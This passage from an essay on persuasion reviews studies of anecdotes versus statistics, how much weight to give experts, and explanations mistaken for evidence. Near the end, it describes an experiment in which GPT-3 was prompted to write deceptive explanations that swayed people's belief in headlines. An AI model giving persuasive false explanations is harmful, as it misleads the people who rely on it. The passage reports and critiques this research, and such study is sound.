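The researchers call the effect very large, since the kind of evidence accounted for 69% of the variance in an analysis by claim. But that analysis used averages over 32 people, which smooth out most of the differences between individuals. The figure was 17% in the analysis by participant. The ranking may depend on the country. In *Cultural differences in the persuasiveness of evidence types and evidence quality*, Hornikx and Hoeken tested the same four kinds of evidence on 600 people and found that their relative persuasiveness differed between France and the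 Netherlands.

### How far one case should move an estimate

The passengers were right to give Thomas Kepers little weight, and probability theory can show how little a single case should change a prediction. Suppose you think a new cultural centre has a 50% chance of making a profit, and your experience is equivalent to about ten earlier cases, five of which succeeded. If you learn that one randomly chosen centre made a profit, your tally becomes 6 out of 11, or 55%. If you instead learn that 240 of 300 randomly chosen centres did, it becomes 245 out of 310, or 79%. One more failure after that should still leave you at 79%.

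One case should change your prediction more when you know less. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) describes experiments in which people guessed whether a randomly selected review of a product was positive. They knew only that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, that starting point is equivalent to having seen one positive and one negative review. So after seeing one negative review, you should put the chance that another is positive at 1 in 3. You should give the same answer after seeing 4 positive reviews out of 13, because adding those two reviews makes it 5 out of 15.

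So it isn't always a mistake to change your estimate as much for one case as for a sample. But further evidence should change an estimate based on one case more easily. One more positive review should bring your estimate back to 50% if you had seen only the single review, but only to 38% if you had seen the thirteen.

These calculations assume that nobody picked the cases to make a point. A mayor who searches through 27 centres for a profitable one will almost certainly find it, because even if each centre had only a 20% chance of making a profit, the chance that at least one did would be 99.8%. The mayor could therefore offer such an example whether centres usually succeed or usually fail, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. If a centre chosen at random had made a profit, the likelihood ratio between an 80% success rate and a 20% success rate would be 4.

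The Doetinchem statistic also had a weakness, because an average profit doesn't show how many centres made a profit. If 5 of the 27 centres earned a million euros each and the other 22 lost 200,000 each, the average would be a small profit, though only 19% of them were profitable.

A single case is good evidence when its outcome is closely tied to the one you want to predict. Suppose a centre in a very similar town would turn out the same way as Doetinchem's 90% of the time. That centre's success should then raise an estimate for Doetinchem from 50% to 90%, which is more than the sample of 300 raised it. If Groningen's centre would turn out the same way as Doetinchem's only 55% of the time, its success should raise the estimate only to 55%. Likewise, Thomas Kepers's experience is better evidence about a colleague in the same office than about the whole country. In later experiments, Hoeken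 and Lettica Hustinx found that people make this distinction. Statistics persuaded more than anecdotes when the claim was general, but a similar case persuaded as well as a statistic when the claim was about another single case.

Causal accounts can also deserve more weight than statistics. Hoeken describes an experiment by Slusher and Anderson on the mistaken belief that AIDS spreads through casual contact. Some participants read about a study that found no transmission among more than 100 people living with a relative who had AIDS. Others read that the virus is not concentrated in saliva, is absent from sweat and can infect someone only in high concentrations. The causal version corrected more mistaken beliefs, which seems reasonable. Finding no cases among 100 people is compatible with a risk of up to about 3%, whereas the facts about the virus explain why the risk should be close to zero.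 But a causal account can fail if it leaves out a cause, such as running costs in Doetinchem.

### Why the reviews of experiments disagree

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have produced different results on whether anecdotes or statistics persuade more. Allen and Preiss (1997) pooled 16 comparisons and found that statistics were more persuasive. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (Zebregs and colleagues, 2015) pooled research on health campaigns and found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, but stories had more effect on what people intended to do.

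Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, pooled 61 papers and found that whether anecdotes or statistics had more influence depended on emotional engagement. Anecdotes had more influence when a threat was severe, when the issue was health, or when it affected the reader personally. Statistics had more influence when the stakes were lower or the issue affected somebody else.

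Differences in what the experiments measured and how much their readers had at stake explain much of the disagreement. Hoeken measured belief about a cultural centre in a town where most readers presumably didn't live, and the findings of both reviews imply that statistics should be more persuasive in that case. By contrast, a campaign urging people to get a medical test concerns their own health, and researchers may measure whether they intend to get it. But if experiments on frightening topics tend to measure intentions, some of the apparent effect of high stakes could come from measuring intentions, or some of the apparent effect of measuring intentions could come from high stakes.

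The distinction between belief and intention also holds up fairly well in research on environmental messages. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories increased intentions to act and people's sense of risk, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on conditions such as a local focus. The evidence on attitudes is less consistent. Oschatz and Marker (2020) found that stories affected attitudes and intentions more than non-narrative messages did, but had no more effect on beliefs. Many of those non-narrative messages may have contained no statistics, however.

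A stronger effect on intentions does not by itself show that people have misjudged the evidence. Someone who already believes that a disease is common may book a test after reading about one patient because the story makes the consequences easier to imagine, even if her estimate of the risk stays the same. It would be an error if the story raised her estimate by more than a single case justifies, because her fear does not make that case more representative.

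### What people remember, and what they can't discard

When people are asked for their beliefs also matters, because the effect of a statistic fades faster than that of a story. In the experiments with product reviews, each person judged three products. They read a statistic about one, such as 4 positive reviews out of 13, and a single review describing the customer's experience for another. For the third, they got no further information. Graeber and colleagues report that statistics at first moved beliefs by about 20 percentage points and stories by about 18. A day later, the effects were about 5 and 12. In the published version, Graeber and colleagues (2024) put the loss at 73% for statistics and 32% for stories.

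The initial response to the stories doesn't look excessive. One review with no description should move the estimate by 17 points. Graeber and colleagues also point out that the description has no objectively correct Bayesian value. If a customer complains about stale fish and a rude waiter, for example, other customers may well have had the same experience. The change overnight is harder to justify, because people had learned nothing new. They had mostly forgotten the statistic, so someone who hears both kinds of evidence and decides later may favour the story without ever having thought it stronger.

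In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) tested the effect of irrelevant stories, which avoided the problem of deciding how much weight a story deserves. They asked 1,500 people to estimate, for each of four companies, the share of analysts who had given it a good evaluation. Each person saw one analyst's verdict on each company, with a matching story for two of them. In the most important cases, people then learned that the information was about a different company, so it should have had no effect on their final estimate. The verdict alone still moved estimates by about 1 point, and the verdict with a story moved them by 4.2 points.

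The extra effect is small but clearly an error. It comes from the story rather than the number of cases, since it disappeared when the researchers used more neutral stories. About a third of it appeared among people who said the story hadn't influenced them, so asking evaluators whether an anecdote swayed them isn't a reliable check. People were also more confident in their estimates after the irrelevant stories, though those estimates were less accurate.

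### Personal experience in moral disagreements

Anecdotes seem to have a special advantage when people disagree about politics. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 studies, mostly of Americans considering somebody on the other side of an issue such as gun control. When people imagined two opponents, they expected to have more respect for the one who relied on facts than for the one who relied on experience (5.58 against 4.99). But when they read about or spoke to a particular opponent, they generally respected that person more if he or she had a relevant personal experience, especially of harm.

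In one study, 1,412 people read about an opponent on immigration policy. The opponent was a layperson with a personal experience, a layperson citing facts, or a scientist citing their own research. The averages were as follows, with higher numbers for truth meaning less doubt:

| Opponent's support | Perceived truth | Perceived rationality | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal experience | 4.77 | 4.02 | 4.64 |
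| Scientist's own research | 4.47 | 4.20 | 4.46 |
| Facts from a layperson | 3.75 | 3.61 | 4.04 |

Kubin and colleagues found that people considered one person's experience truer than scientific research, a result they find striking. They measured how much people doubted what an opponent said and how much they respected the opponent, not whether they believed in the opponent's policy. Someone can fully accept that a stray bullet hit a stranger's daughter and still oppose stricter gun laws. Kubin and colleagues say that they leave persuasion aside. Their results therefore don't conflict with the finding that statistics have more effect on beliefs, and they don't show that people think one experience proves a general claim.

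Doubting the facts more than the experience can also be reasonable. Someone who describes being shot may be lying but is unlikely to be mistaken, while someone who quotes a murder rate may be honest and still have misread it, taken it from a biased source or picked the one year that suits the argument. To find out whether people overrate experience as evidence, researchers would have to ask them how likely the policy is to reduce deaths, before and after they hear each kind of support.

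In another study, 508 people considered someone who agreed or disagreed with them, either about a moral issue or about something like which blender is best. They doubted facts most when an opponent offered them on a moral issue, which is harder to defend. Laypeople can misread statistics whichever side they are on, so that risk can't explain why disagreement made such a difference. Participants might have had good reason to think the other side's facts were less accurate, but the same pattern would appear if they simply disliked what the facts implied.

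## When an expert says so

In the Dutch experiment with twenty claims, rail passengers found a claim about as likely when a professor vouched for it as when a large study supported it. That can be sensible, since most people can't run the study themselves. But people can misjudge an expert's word by accepting it on a subject the expert doesn't know, or by rejecting it on a subject she does.

### Walton's scheme

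Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, gives the argument from expert opinion a standard form:

- The source is an expert in a subject that includes the claim.
- The source asserts the claim.
- Therefore, the claim is true.

In Walton's example, Bob is an expert in astronomy and says that Pluto is not a planet. Astronomers make mistakes, so the argument from Bob's expertise to that conclusion is not deductively valid. Walton calls it defeasible, meaning it is reasonable to accept the conclusion for now and drop it if a good objection turns up.

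The objections come from the six critical questions that the Stanford Encyclopedia applied to Einstein's views on nuclear weapons. Walton calls them the expertise, field, opinion, trustworthiness, consistency and backup evidence questions. He also considers who has to answer them, since a critic could otherwise defeat any appeal to an expert just by asking questions. If a critic asks what evidence Bob has, whoever cited Bob must supply some or give up the argument. If the critic asks whether Bob is trustworthy, or whether other astronomers disagree with him, the argument stands until the critic offers evidence for the doubt.

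Walton notes that people often cite experts without naming them. A listener who is told "Experts say that Pluto is not a planet" has no particular expert to ask the questions about. He also warns of a halo effect, in which people give an authority too much credit, partly because a layperson who questions an expert can look presumptuous.

### How far an endorsement should move belief

A listener who has asked all six questions still needs to decide how much the expert's word should change her mind. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. In this model, a source is reliable with probability *r*. A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one answers at random.

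If the claim is true, a reliable source will endorse it and an unreliable one will do so half the time. The chance of an endorsement is therefore *r* + (1 − *r*)/2. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source can endorse it, and the chance is (1 − *r*)/2. Dividing the first by the second gives

likelihood ratio = (1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)

If you think a claim is 20% likely to be true, your odds are 1 to 4. If *r* is 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 3, so an endorsement should raise your odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. If *r* is 0.1, the ratio is only about 1.2, so the endorsement should raise your estimate to about 23%. In both cases you should still think the claim is probably false.

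The endorsement should also change what you think of the source. A reliable source would endorse a claim like this only 20% of the time, because that is how often such claims are true, while an unreliable one would endorse it 50% of the time. For a claim that starts at 20%, the model gives these results:

| Trust in the source before | Belief in the claim after | Trust in the source after |
|---|---|---|
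| 90% | 83% | 78% |
| 50% | 43% | 29% |
| 10% | 23% | 4% |

So the listener should believe the claim more and trust the source less. The commentator in the discussion of belief bias was this kind of source.

A source can mislead through ignorance or dishonesty, and the single number *r* doesn't distinguish between them. *The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) turns Walton's scheme into a Bayesian network, a diagram of which probabilities depend on which others, with expertise and trustworthiness as separate factors. In two experiments, people rated how convincing a claim was after an expert had supported it. Their ratings broadly matched the model's predictions.

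It helps to consider expertise and honesty separately because the value of each depends on the other. Suppose an adviser's answer is informative only if she both knows the truth and tells it, and that the claim initially has a 20% chance of being true. If she is certainly honest, raising her chance of knowing from 50% to 90% should raise belief in the claim after she endorses it from 43% to 83%. If she has only a 10% chance of being honest, the same gain in knowledge should raise it only from 22% to 23%. Adding separate scores for expertise and honesty would therefore give a dishonest expert far too much credit.

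Ratings that follow such a model show that people combine their beliefs about a source sensibly. People can still be wrong about how much the source knows or how honest it is.

### Surprising claims and trust in the source

Collins and colleagues tested whether people adjust their trust in a source as well as their belief in the claim. In one experiment, 99 people, mostly recruited through Lund University in Sweden, rated how convincing claims were from 0 to 10. Some read that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and others read the same about drinking plenty of fluids. They then imagined hearing the claim from Michael, who was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and rated it again. On average, reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.8 points and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7. When 79 people did the task online, the changes were 2.2 points up and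 1.7 down.

In a parallel experiment, 131 people rated the source before and after learning what he had claimed. Expected claims raised his rating by 0.45 points, and unexpected claims lowered it by 1.12. Online, expected claims had about the same effect, but unexpected ones lowered the rating by only 0.2 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

The weaker result online may be less of a failure than it looks, because the unexpected claims were less surprising to people there. Comparable groups had rated those claims 3.0 out of 10 in the first sample and 4.3 in the online sample. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, the model predicts a fall in trust from 50% to 37% in the first sample, but only to 46% online.

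In a third experiment, 416 people judged claims without any mention of reliability. They imagined overhearing Michael make an expected or an unexpected claim, and then say that a new medicine prevents heart attacks and strokes. They found second claims like this one 0.64 points more convincing when the first had been expected. The model implies a difference in the same direction. If a source has an even chance of being reliable and the second claim starts at 50%, hearing the source make that claim should raise its probability to 81% when the first claim was 80% likely, but only to 64% when the first was 20% likely.

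In the coin-tossing model, an unreliable source answers at random, so his word carries no information and shouldn't lower anyone's belief in a claim. But people's belief did fall when they heard a claim from an unreliable source. Collins and colleagues think a rival model fits their results better. In that model, a source can be wrong more often than right, so his asserting a claim is evidence against it. It is hard to see why a drug addict would be wrong about cough remedies more often than a coin toss. Readers may instead have assumed at first that the unattributed claim came from somebody respectable, then believed it less when they learned that the source was Michael.

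### Experts outside their field

Much of the evidence that people trust authorities too readily comes from their reactions to statements they can't evaluate. In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two meaningless statements. Both came from a website that strings New Age buzzwords into grammatical sentences. One statement appeared with a photograph of a scientist and a chalkboard of equations, and the other with a photograph of a spiritual leader and a purple galaxy. The pairings varied from person to person.

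People rated nonsense from a scientist 0.70 points more credible, on a seven-point scale, than nonsense from a spiritual leader. They found the scientist more credible in all 24 countries, and both religious and non-religious people did so, though the difference was smaller among religious people. About 76% of participants rated the scientist's statement at or above the middle of the scale, compared with 55% for the spiritual leader's.

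No participant saw a statement without an author, so the scientist may have added credibility, the spiritual leader may have reduced it, or both. Hoogeveen and colleagues mention another study, in which nonsense seemed more profound when it was attributed to a famous source such as Aristotle or the Dalai Lama than when it had no author. But people can find a sentence profound without believing it, so that result doesn't establish that naming a source adds credibility.

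By Walton's questions, the scientist's endorsement was worthless, because a meaningless statement contains no claim for him to support. He also seems to fail the field question, since the researchers had introduced him as an authority on particle physics and the statement used New Age buzzwords. Those buzzwords were, if anything, closer to the spiritual leader's field.

Hoogeveen and colleagues argue against concluding that people are simply gullible. The median rating was the middle of the scale, which may have meant "I can't tell". Participants also had nothing to gain by being accurate. And when you can't evaluate a statement, it makes sense to judge it by its source, particularly as scientists have often been right about things that sound absurd, such as preventing a disease by injecting a virus. This is a fair defence of trusting a physicist about physics you don't understand. But the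 participants' mistake was to think there might be something to understand, and they would have avoided it by recognising nonsense, not by trusting scientists less.

Hornikx (2006), in *Cultural Differences In The Persuasiveness Of Normatively Strong And Normatively Weak Expert Evidence*, tested more directly whether an expert's field matters to people, using claims that made sense. He asked 300 Dutch and 300 French students how probable various claims were, such as that waiters get bigger tips if they repeat orders word for word. Some claims were supported by a professor in a relevant field, some by a professor in an irrelevant field, and some had no support, as a baseline.

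The Dutch students found professors from a relevant field more persuasive than professors from an irrelevant one, but the field made no detectable difference to the French students. Professors from an irrelevant field persuaded both groups about equally, so the French students were not more easily taken in by them.

Hornikx also asked the students whether each professor had enough expertise to judge the claim. On a five-point scale, the Dutch students rated relevant professors 3.30 and irrelevant ones 2.33, while the French students rated them 3.02 and 2.61. The French students did notice a difference in expertise, though a smaller one, but it didn't affect what they believed. By their own ratings, they should have given the relevant professors somewhat more weight. Hoeken found the same gap between judgment and belief with the dissimilar town in his streetlight experiment.

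Hornikx suggests that French schools may encourage pupils to think teachers know everything. But the two groups scored about the same on questionnaires measuring authoritarian attitudes and preference for information from experts. The French students were also no more persuaded by a figure such as 78% of 314 people than by one such as 35% of 46 people. Respect for professors can't explain that, so whatever made them less responsive to the quality of evidence seems to have affected more than their view of experts.

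Karaslaan, Hohenberger and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Informal Argumentation*, report that Indian participants, like the French, paid less attention than the Dutch to whether an expert's field was relevant. Hornikx had left open whether such groups have different norms or respond differently to the same norm. Karaslaan and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, in which people all combine evidence by Bayes' rule but start with different beliefs about how reliable sources are.

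They tested this in Turkey and England because Turkish past-tense verbs must show whether the speaker saw an event or only heard about it, while in English this is optional. A Bayesian model fitted the ratings from both countries well, with different parameter values for each. Because the researchers estimated those values from the ratings themselves, the good fit supports the model less than a successful prediction would have.

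If they are right, a student who gives a lot of weight to a chemist's view of tipping may be reasoning well from the belief that professors know about most things. That belief can still be false. How often chemists are right about tipping doesn't depend on the listener's nationality, so the student would be making a factual mistake about what professors know, and would need to correct that rather than learn about probability.

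### Refusing an expert who knows

The evidence for the opposite error, giving experts too little weight, is weaker. Low ratings for politicians and celebrities with no relevant expertise don't show it, and the rail passengers gave the professors plenty of weight.

Better evidence comes from an experiment reported in *How many laypeople holding a popular opinion are needed to counter an expert opinion?* (Hornikx, Harris and Boekema, 2017). The experiment asked 146 Dutch people to imagine that a professor of retail marketing, who is right about such things 80% of the time, expects a car-free street to attract more shoppers. A group of road workers, each right 52.5% of the time, disagrees with him. Participants were asked how many road workers it would take to outweigh the professor.

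The professor's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. Each road worker's has a ratio of 52.5/47.5, or about 1.105. If the road workers formed their opinions independently, their ratios multiply, and fourteen of them give a combined ratio of just over 4, enough to match the professor's.

The researchers varied the expert's accuracy from 75% to 99.99% and the laypeople's from 51% to 60%. Participants sensibly asked for more laypeople when the expert was more accurate, and for fewer when the laypeople were more accurate. The Bayesian answers explained 54% of the variance in the average responses.

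That figure measures how closely the two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether people's answers were big enough. In the most extreme case, it should take about 230 laypeople who are each right 51% of the time to outweigh an expert who is right 99.99% of the time. No average answer went above 60. The correct answer was also above 60 in two of the other 24 combinations, so people let too small a crowd overrule the expert in at least three of the 25.

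Participants may not have believed that an expert could be right 99.99% of the time, which Hornikx and colleagues concede is arguably unrealistic. Someone who thought she was right 90% of the time would need only 55 laypeople. But people also asked for too few laypeople when the expert was right 95% of the time, which is easier to believe. Assuming that the laypeople copied one another doesn't explain the low numbers either, because even more laypeople should then be needed. It remains unclear whether participants underestimated the expert or overestimated the crowd.

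Outside the laboratory, listeners aren't told an expert's success rate, and they may judge the expert by whether the claim sounds right. Suppose a listener is 90% sure that a scientist is reliable, but thinks the scientist's latest claim has only a 1% chance of being true. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, hearing the claim should raise her belief in it to 16% and lower her trust in the scientist to 15%. If the claim is in fact true, following the model has made her lose confidence in someone who was right. Collins and colleagues think this process could contribute to political polarisation, because each side will come to distrust whoever says things it doesn't expect.

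People can even treat expert agreement as evidence against a claim. Hoogeveen and colleagues mention that strong conservatives who distrust science may become less convinced that humans cause global warming when they learn that scientists agree on it. This is consistent with Bayes' rule if they think climate scientists are more likely to agree on this when it is false than when it is true. As with the student and the chemist, the mistake is in what the person believes about the experts.

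Calling either response an error requires knowing how reliable experts are, and some philosophers think they are not very reliable. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that nobody has therefore justified treating their judgments as evidence. According to Walton, Mizrahi had earlier cited studies in which experts did only slightly better than chance. Walton replies that Mizrahi considers only the bare argument "an expert says so, therefore it is true" and leaves out the other premises. But Walton also takes experts' failures seriously, and cites a book by the journalist David Freedman, who concluded that about two thirds of the findings in leading medical journals turn out to be wrong.

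Two people with the same bias can differ in accuracy. An engineer may be as overconfident as her neighbour and still know far more about bridges. Published findings can be good evidence even if Freedman's figure is right. If only 5% of the ideas researchers test are true, but a third of the published ones are, publication raises the odds that an idea is true from 1:19 to 1:2, a likelihood ratio of 9.5. Mizrahi's argument is stronger where experts barely beat chance. On a yes-or-no question, the answer of an expert who is right 55% of the time has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

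The answer must therefore vary from field to field. *On a Razor's Edge* derives its critical questions largely from examples of bad arguments. Such examples are useful for finding out how appeals to experts go wrong, but not how often. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme* (2022) instead reconstructs Walton's questions from studies of what makes experts reliable, and incorporates the reconstructed questions into a Bayesian network.

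### Judging an argument by its audience

Sometimes a listener can't follow an argument, or never hears it, but can see how other people react. Mercier and Strickland (2012) ran four experiments on what people infer from such reactions, reported in *Evaluating Arguments From the Reaction of the Audience*. They found that participants could use the audience's size, expertise and motivation as clues to how good an argument was, but found no evidence that participants considered how diverse the audience was.

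Using the first three clues is reasonable. If a room of engineers accepts an argument about a bridge, their acceptance is expert testimony that the argument is good, and it is stronger evidence if they had hoped to reject the conclusion. But someone who relies on their acceptance hasn't evaluated the argument herself, so her approval adds no evidence to theirs. A second listener who treats her approval as further evidence is counting the engineers' judgment twice.

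The diversity of an audience should matter for a similar reason. Suppose ten listeners approve of an argument, and each is right about such arguments 60% of the time. If they judge independently, their approval has a combined likelihood ratio of about 58. If all ten follow the same commentator, who is also right 60% of the time, the ratio is only 1.5. Anyone who only counts how many listeners approve can therefore mistake one person's opinion for ten independent ones. A varied audience is less likely to share a single source or blind spot.

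## Explanations taken for evidence

A listener who doesn't want to rely on an expert's word can ask "How do you know?" to get evidence that a claim is true, or "Why does that happen?" to get an explanation, which usually takes the claim for granted and describes what causes it. Hahn and Tešić, in *Argument and Explanation*, treat the two as closely related but distinct. People often give an explanation when they are asked for evidence.

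Suppose someone claims that children fail at school mainly because their parents take too little interest. Asked how she knows, she says that when parents never ask about homework, the child stops doing it, falls behind and eventually gives up. This is a believable account of how a lack of interest could cause failure, but it gives little reason to think that it usually does. She would need evidence such as a comparison showing that children with uninterested parents fail more often than other children. Even that wouldn't prove her claim, since poverty could cause both the lack of interest and the failure. But the comparison could have counted against her claim, whereas she could have told the same story however often each group failed.

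### Asking people how they know

The psychologist Deanna Kuhn interviewed 160 people, from teenagers to people in their sixties, about why children fail at school, why released prisoners return to crime and what causes unemployment. After people gave a cause, she asked how they knew and what evidence they would use to convince somebody else. She counted an answer as genuine evidence if it was distinct from the person's theory and bore on whether the theory was correct, even if it wasn't convincing. On average, only about 40% of people gave genuine evidence on a given topic. *Science as Argument* (Kuhn, 1993) summarises the results, which she had published as a book in 1991.

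Many of the others gave what Kuhn calls pseudoevidence, a story about how the cause might produce the effect. One woman thought that prisoners return to crime because they want the attention and security of prison. When she was pressed for evidence, she said that prisoners have food and a bed, while people outside fear and reject them. When she was pressed for particular facts, she added that it is hard to start again among people who won't forgive you. Her answers made the theory more plausible, but none of them gave a reason to think that prisoners do reoffend in order to go back.

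Education made a large difference. *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning* (Brem and Rips, 1995) reports that, on the topic of school failure, 66% of people with a college education gave genuine evidence, compared with 29% of those without. Familiarity with a topic seemed to have no effect, according to Baron's (1992) review, *The Skills of Argument by Deanna Kuhn*, although Kuhn had included only five teachers and five parole officers to test this. Five graduate students in philosophy answered every question successfully.

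People who told a story when asked for evidence may just have misunderstood the question, though Baron points out that Kuhn repeated her questions in several forms. Most people also said that what they had offered proved their theory, and those with better evidence were no more confident than those with worse. They were misjudging how much support they had given, which is a clearer mistake than failing to produce data in an interview.

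Kuhn also showed people useless evidence, such as a description of one prisoner that mentioned no possible causes. Most took it to support their own theory, and only the philosophers consistently called it useless. Baron wonders what the philosophers would have said about useful evidence, since they would have rejected that too if they were just harder to please.

### Stories when data are missing

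Few people have statistics about prisoners to hand. Brem and Rips suspected that Kuhn's interviewees knew what evidence was but had none to offer, and didn't realise that they could describe a study they would like to see. Brem and Rips asked 20 people who had completed at least two years of college for their opinions on 16 questions like Kuhn's. Half answered Kuhn's question about what evidence they would give. The other half described the ideal evidence, imagining that they could get any information they needed.

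Among answers that offered either a story or evidence, genuine evidence made up 35% of responses to Kuhn's question and 58% of responses to the question about ideal evidence. So lack of data explains only part of Kuhn's result, because people asked to imagine unlimited resources still told stories in about three answers out of ten. They were also as satisfied with their general stories as the people who answered Kuhn's question were with theirs.

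Brem and Rips then gave students ready-made arguments to rate, with 7 as the strongest. In one experiment, 24 students saw a single argument for each opinion. In the next, 20 students saw all eight kinds of argument for an opinion on the same page and were encouraged to compare them. These are some of the average ratings:

| Argument | Seen alone | Seen with the others |
|---|---|---|
| General story about how the cause works | 4.09 | 3.24 |
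| Story about a particular case | 4.25 | 2.96 |
| Effect present with the cause and absent without it, in several cases | 4.23 | 4.11 |
| Field study with random assignment | 4.35 | 4.66 |

Students who saw one argument at a time rated a general story almost as highly as a randomised study. Students who could compare the two rated the study 1.4 points higher. As with the side-by-side syllogisms, comparison seems to remove much of the error, though these were small groups of students at one university. People apparently can distinguish a story from a study but don't think of the study when nobody mentions one.

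*Explanation and Evidence in Informal Argument* (Brem and Rips, 2000) reports four later experiments in which merely mentioning a source of data changed how people rated explanations and evidence, and which of the two they produced. Participants could also explicitly consider the availability of evidence when judging an argument. Brem and Rips conclude that many people understand the difference between explanations and evidence but substitute explanations when evidence is scarce.

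How much a lack of cited evidence counts against a claim depends on what evidence was available. If school records are easy to consult and would support a true claim about parents 80% of the time but a false one only 20% of the time, an honest advocate who has looked at them and offers only a story has probably found nothing helpful. Her failure to cite them has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 divided by 0.8, so it should cut the odds of her claim to a quarter of what they were. If no records exist, her failure to cite any doesn't count against her claim, but it doesn't make her story stronger evidence either.

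Brem and Rips defend stories on practical grounds. A parent whose child is failing has to act before anyone runs a study, and a plausible story can narrow down what to try first. But people can forget which parts of the story were assumptions. That seems easy to do, because few people mention the weakness of explanations even when asked to assess them. According to Education for Thinking's *Performance levels in citing epistemic strengths and weaknesses of arguments*, Kuhn and Felton (2000) asked groups ranging from young teenagers to graduate students about the strengths and weaknesses of arguments. Between 30% and 60% of each group said that a strength of an explanation was that it gave a reason. At most 26% of any group objected that it could be wrong or was only a theory.

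### Irrelevant neuroscience

In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested whether irrelevant talk about the brain interferes with people's ability to tell good explanations from bad ones. They described 18 psychological findings and asked people to rate how satisfying they found an explanation of each, from −3 to 3. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it.

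The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one was that people make more mistakes judging what others know than judging what they know themselves, which just restates the finding. Some participants saw versions which added that brain scans trace the curse to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. The addition sounds informative but tells readers little, because the description of the experiment had already made clear that people were thinking about their own knowledge. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* makes the general point that the added jargon was irrelevant mainly because it restated what people already knew in the language of neuroscience.

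Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. The novices and students also found explanations more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience, especially bad explanations. The experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when they included it.

The effect has held up fairly well. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 people. It found a mild but statistically very secure effect among laypeople. Other experiments have ruled out the extra length of the text as the explanation.

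Väth and colleagues also ran an online replication, in which 430 people with different levels of expertise each rated up to four explanations. Good explanations received an average rating of 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a surprisingly small difference given that the bad ones explained nothing. In their statistical model, adding neuroscience to an explanation roughly doubled the odds of a higher rating from someone whose highest qualification was a high-school diploma. Replacing a circular explanation with a good one had about the same effect. For neuroscientists at postdoctoral level or above, adding neuroscience cut the odds by about 40%.

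Unlike Weisberg and colleagues, they found no sign that the neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones. If they are right, irrelevant neuroscience lowers people's standard for accepting an explanation, as in the experiments on belief bias, but doesn't make them worse at telling good explanations from bad.

Ratings also depend on which finding is being explained. In a classroom exercise that Väth and colleagues analysed, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated only explanations of the curse of knowledge, on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and made little difference to the bad one's. In the online experiment, ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations, so a study that uses only one or two findings could easily give misleading results.

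The effect may not be limited to neuroscience. Väth and colleagues report that Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found a similar preference across several sciences for explanations with irrelevant details from a more basic science, such as chemistry in a biology explanation. People who had taken science courses or had higher scientific literacy were better at separating good explanations from bad. Preferring details from a more basic science is often sensible, as when the motion of molecules explains heat, but it misleads people when the details only rename what needs explaining. Brain pictures seem to have little special power to persuade, though many people suspect they do. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* reports little support for the idea and notes that the 2008 experiments, often cited as evidence for it, used no pictures.

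The lay participants were rating how good the explanation was, and a restatement doesn't become an explanation because readers trust the writer. Their trust might still justify believing her claim, since one could argue that a writer who mentions brain scans probably knows some science.

### False explanations from an AI system

The neuroscience experiments measured satisfaction, while Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, measured how explanations affect belief. They asked 1,192 Americans to each rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the statement true or false, and people could revise their rating. Some people saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation. About half of the AI's feedback was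 wrong, which participants learned only at the end.

The explanations came from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The researchers gave it a headline followed by "This is TRUE because…" or "This is FALSE because…" and let it complete the sentence. They then selected one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. They did the same for 28 trivia statements.

For headlines, most of the effect came from the false verdict alone, which raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. For trivia, false verdicts alone had larger effects than for headlines, and adding explanations made no detectable difference. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so don't need an explanation to be convinced. The experiment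 doesn't show that false explanations are generally more persuasive than false verdicts.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed headline ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest that novelty may be the reason, but the limits of the rating scale could also explain the difference. Someone who has correctly rated a true headline at 4 on the five-point scale can move up by only one point but down by three. If people's first guesses tend to be right, deceptive explanations have more room to change them. The comparison was not part of the preregistered analysis, so it is weak evidence that falsehoods are inherently more convincing.

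### Logical validity as a safeguard

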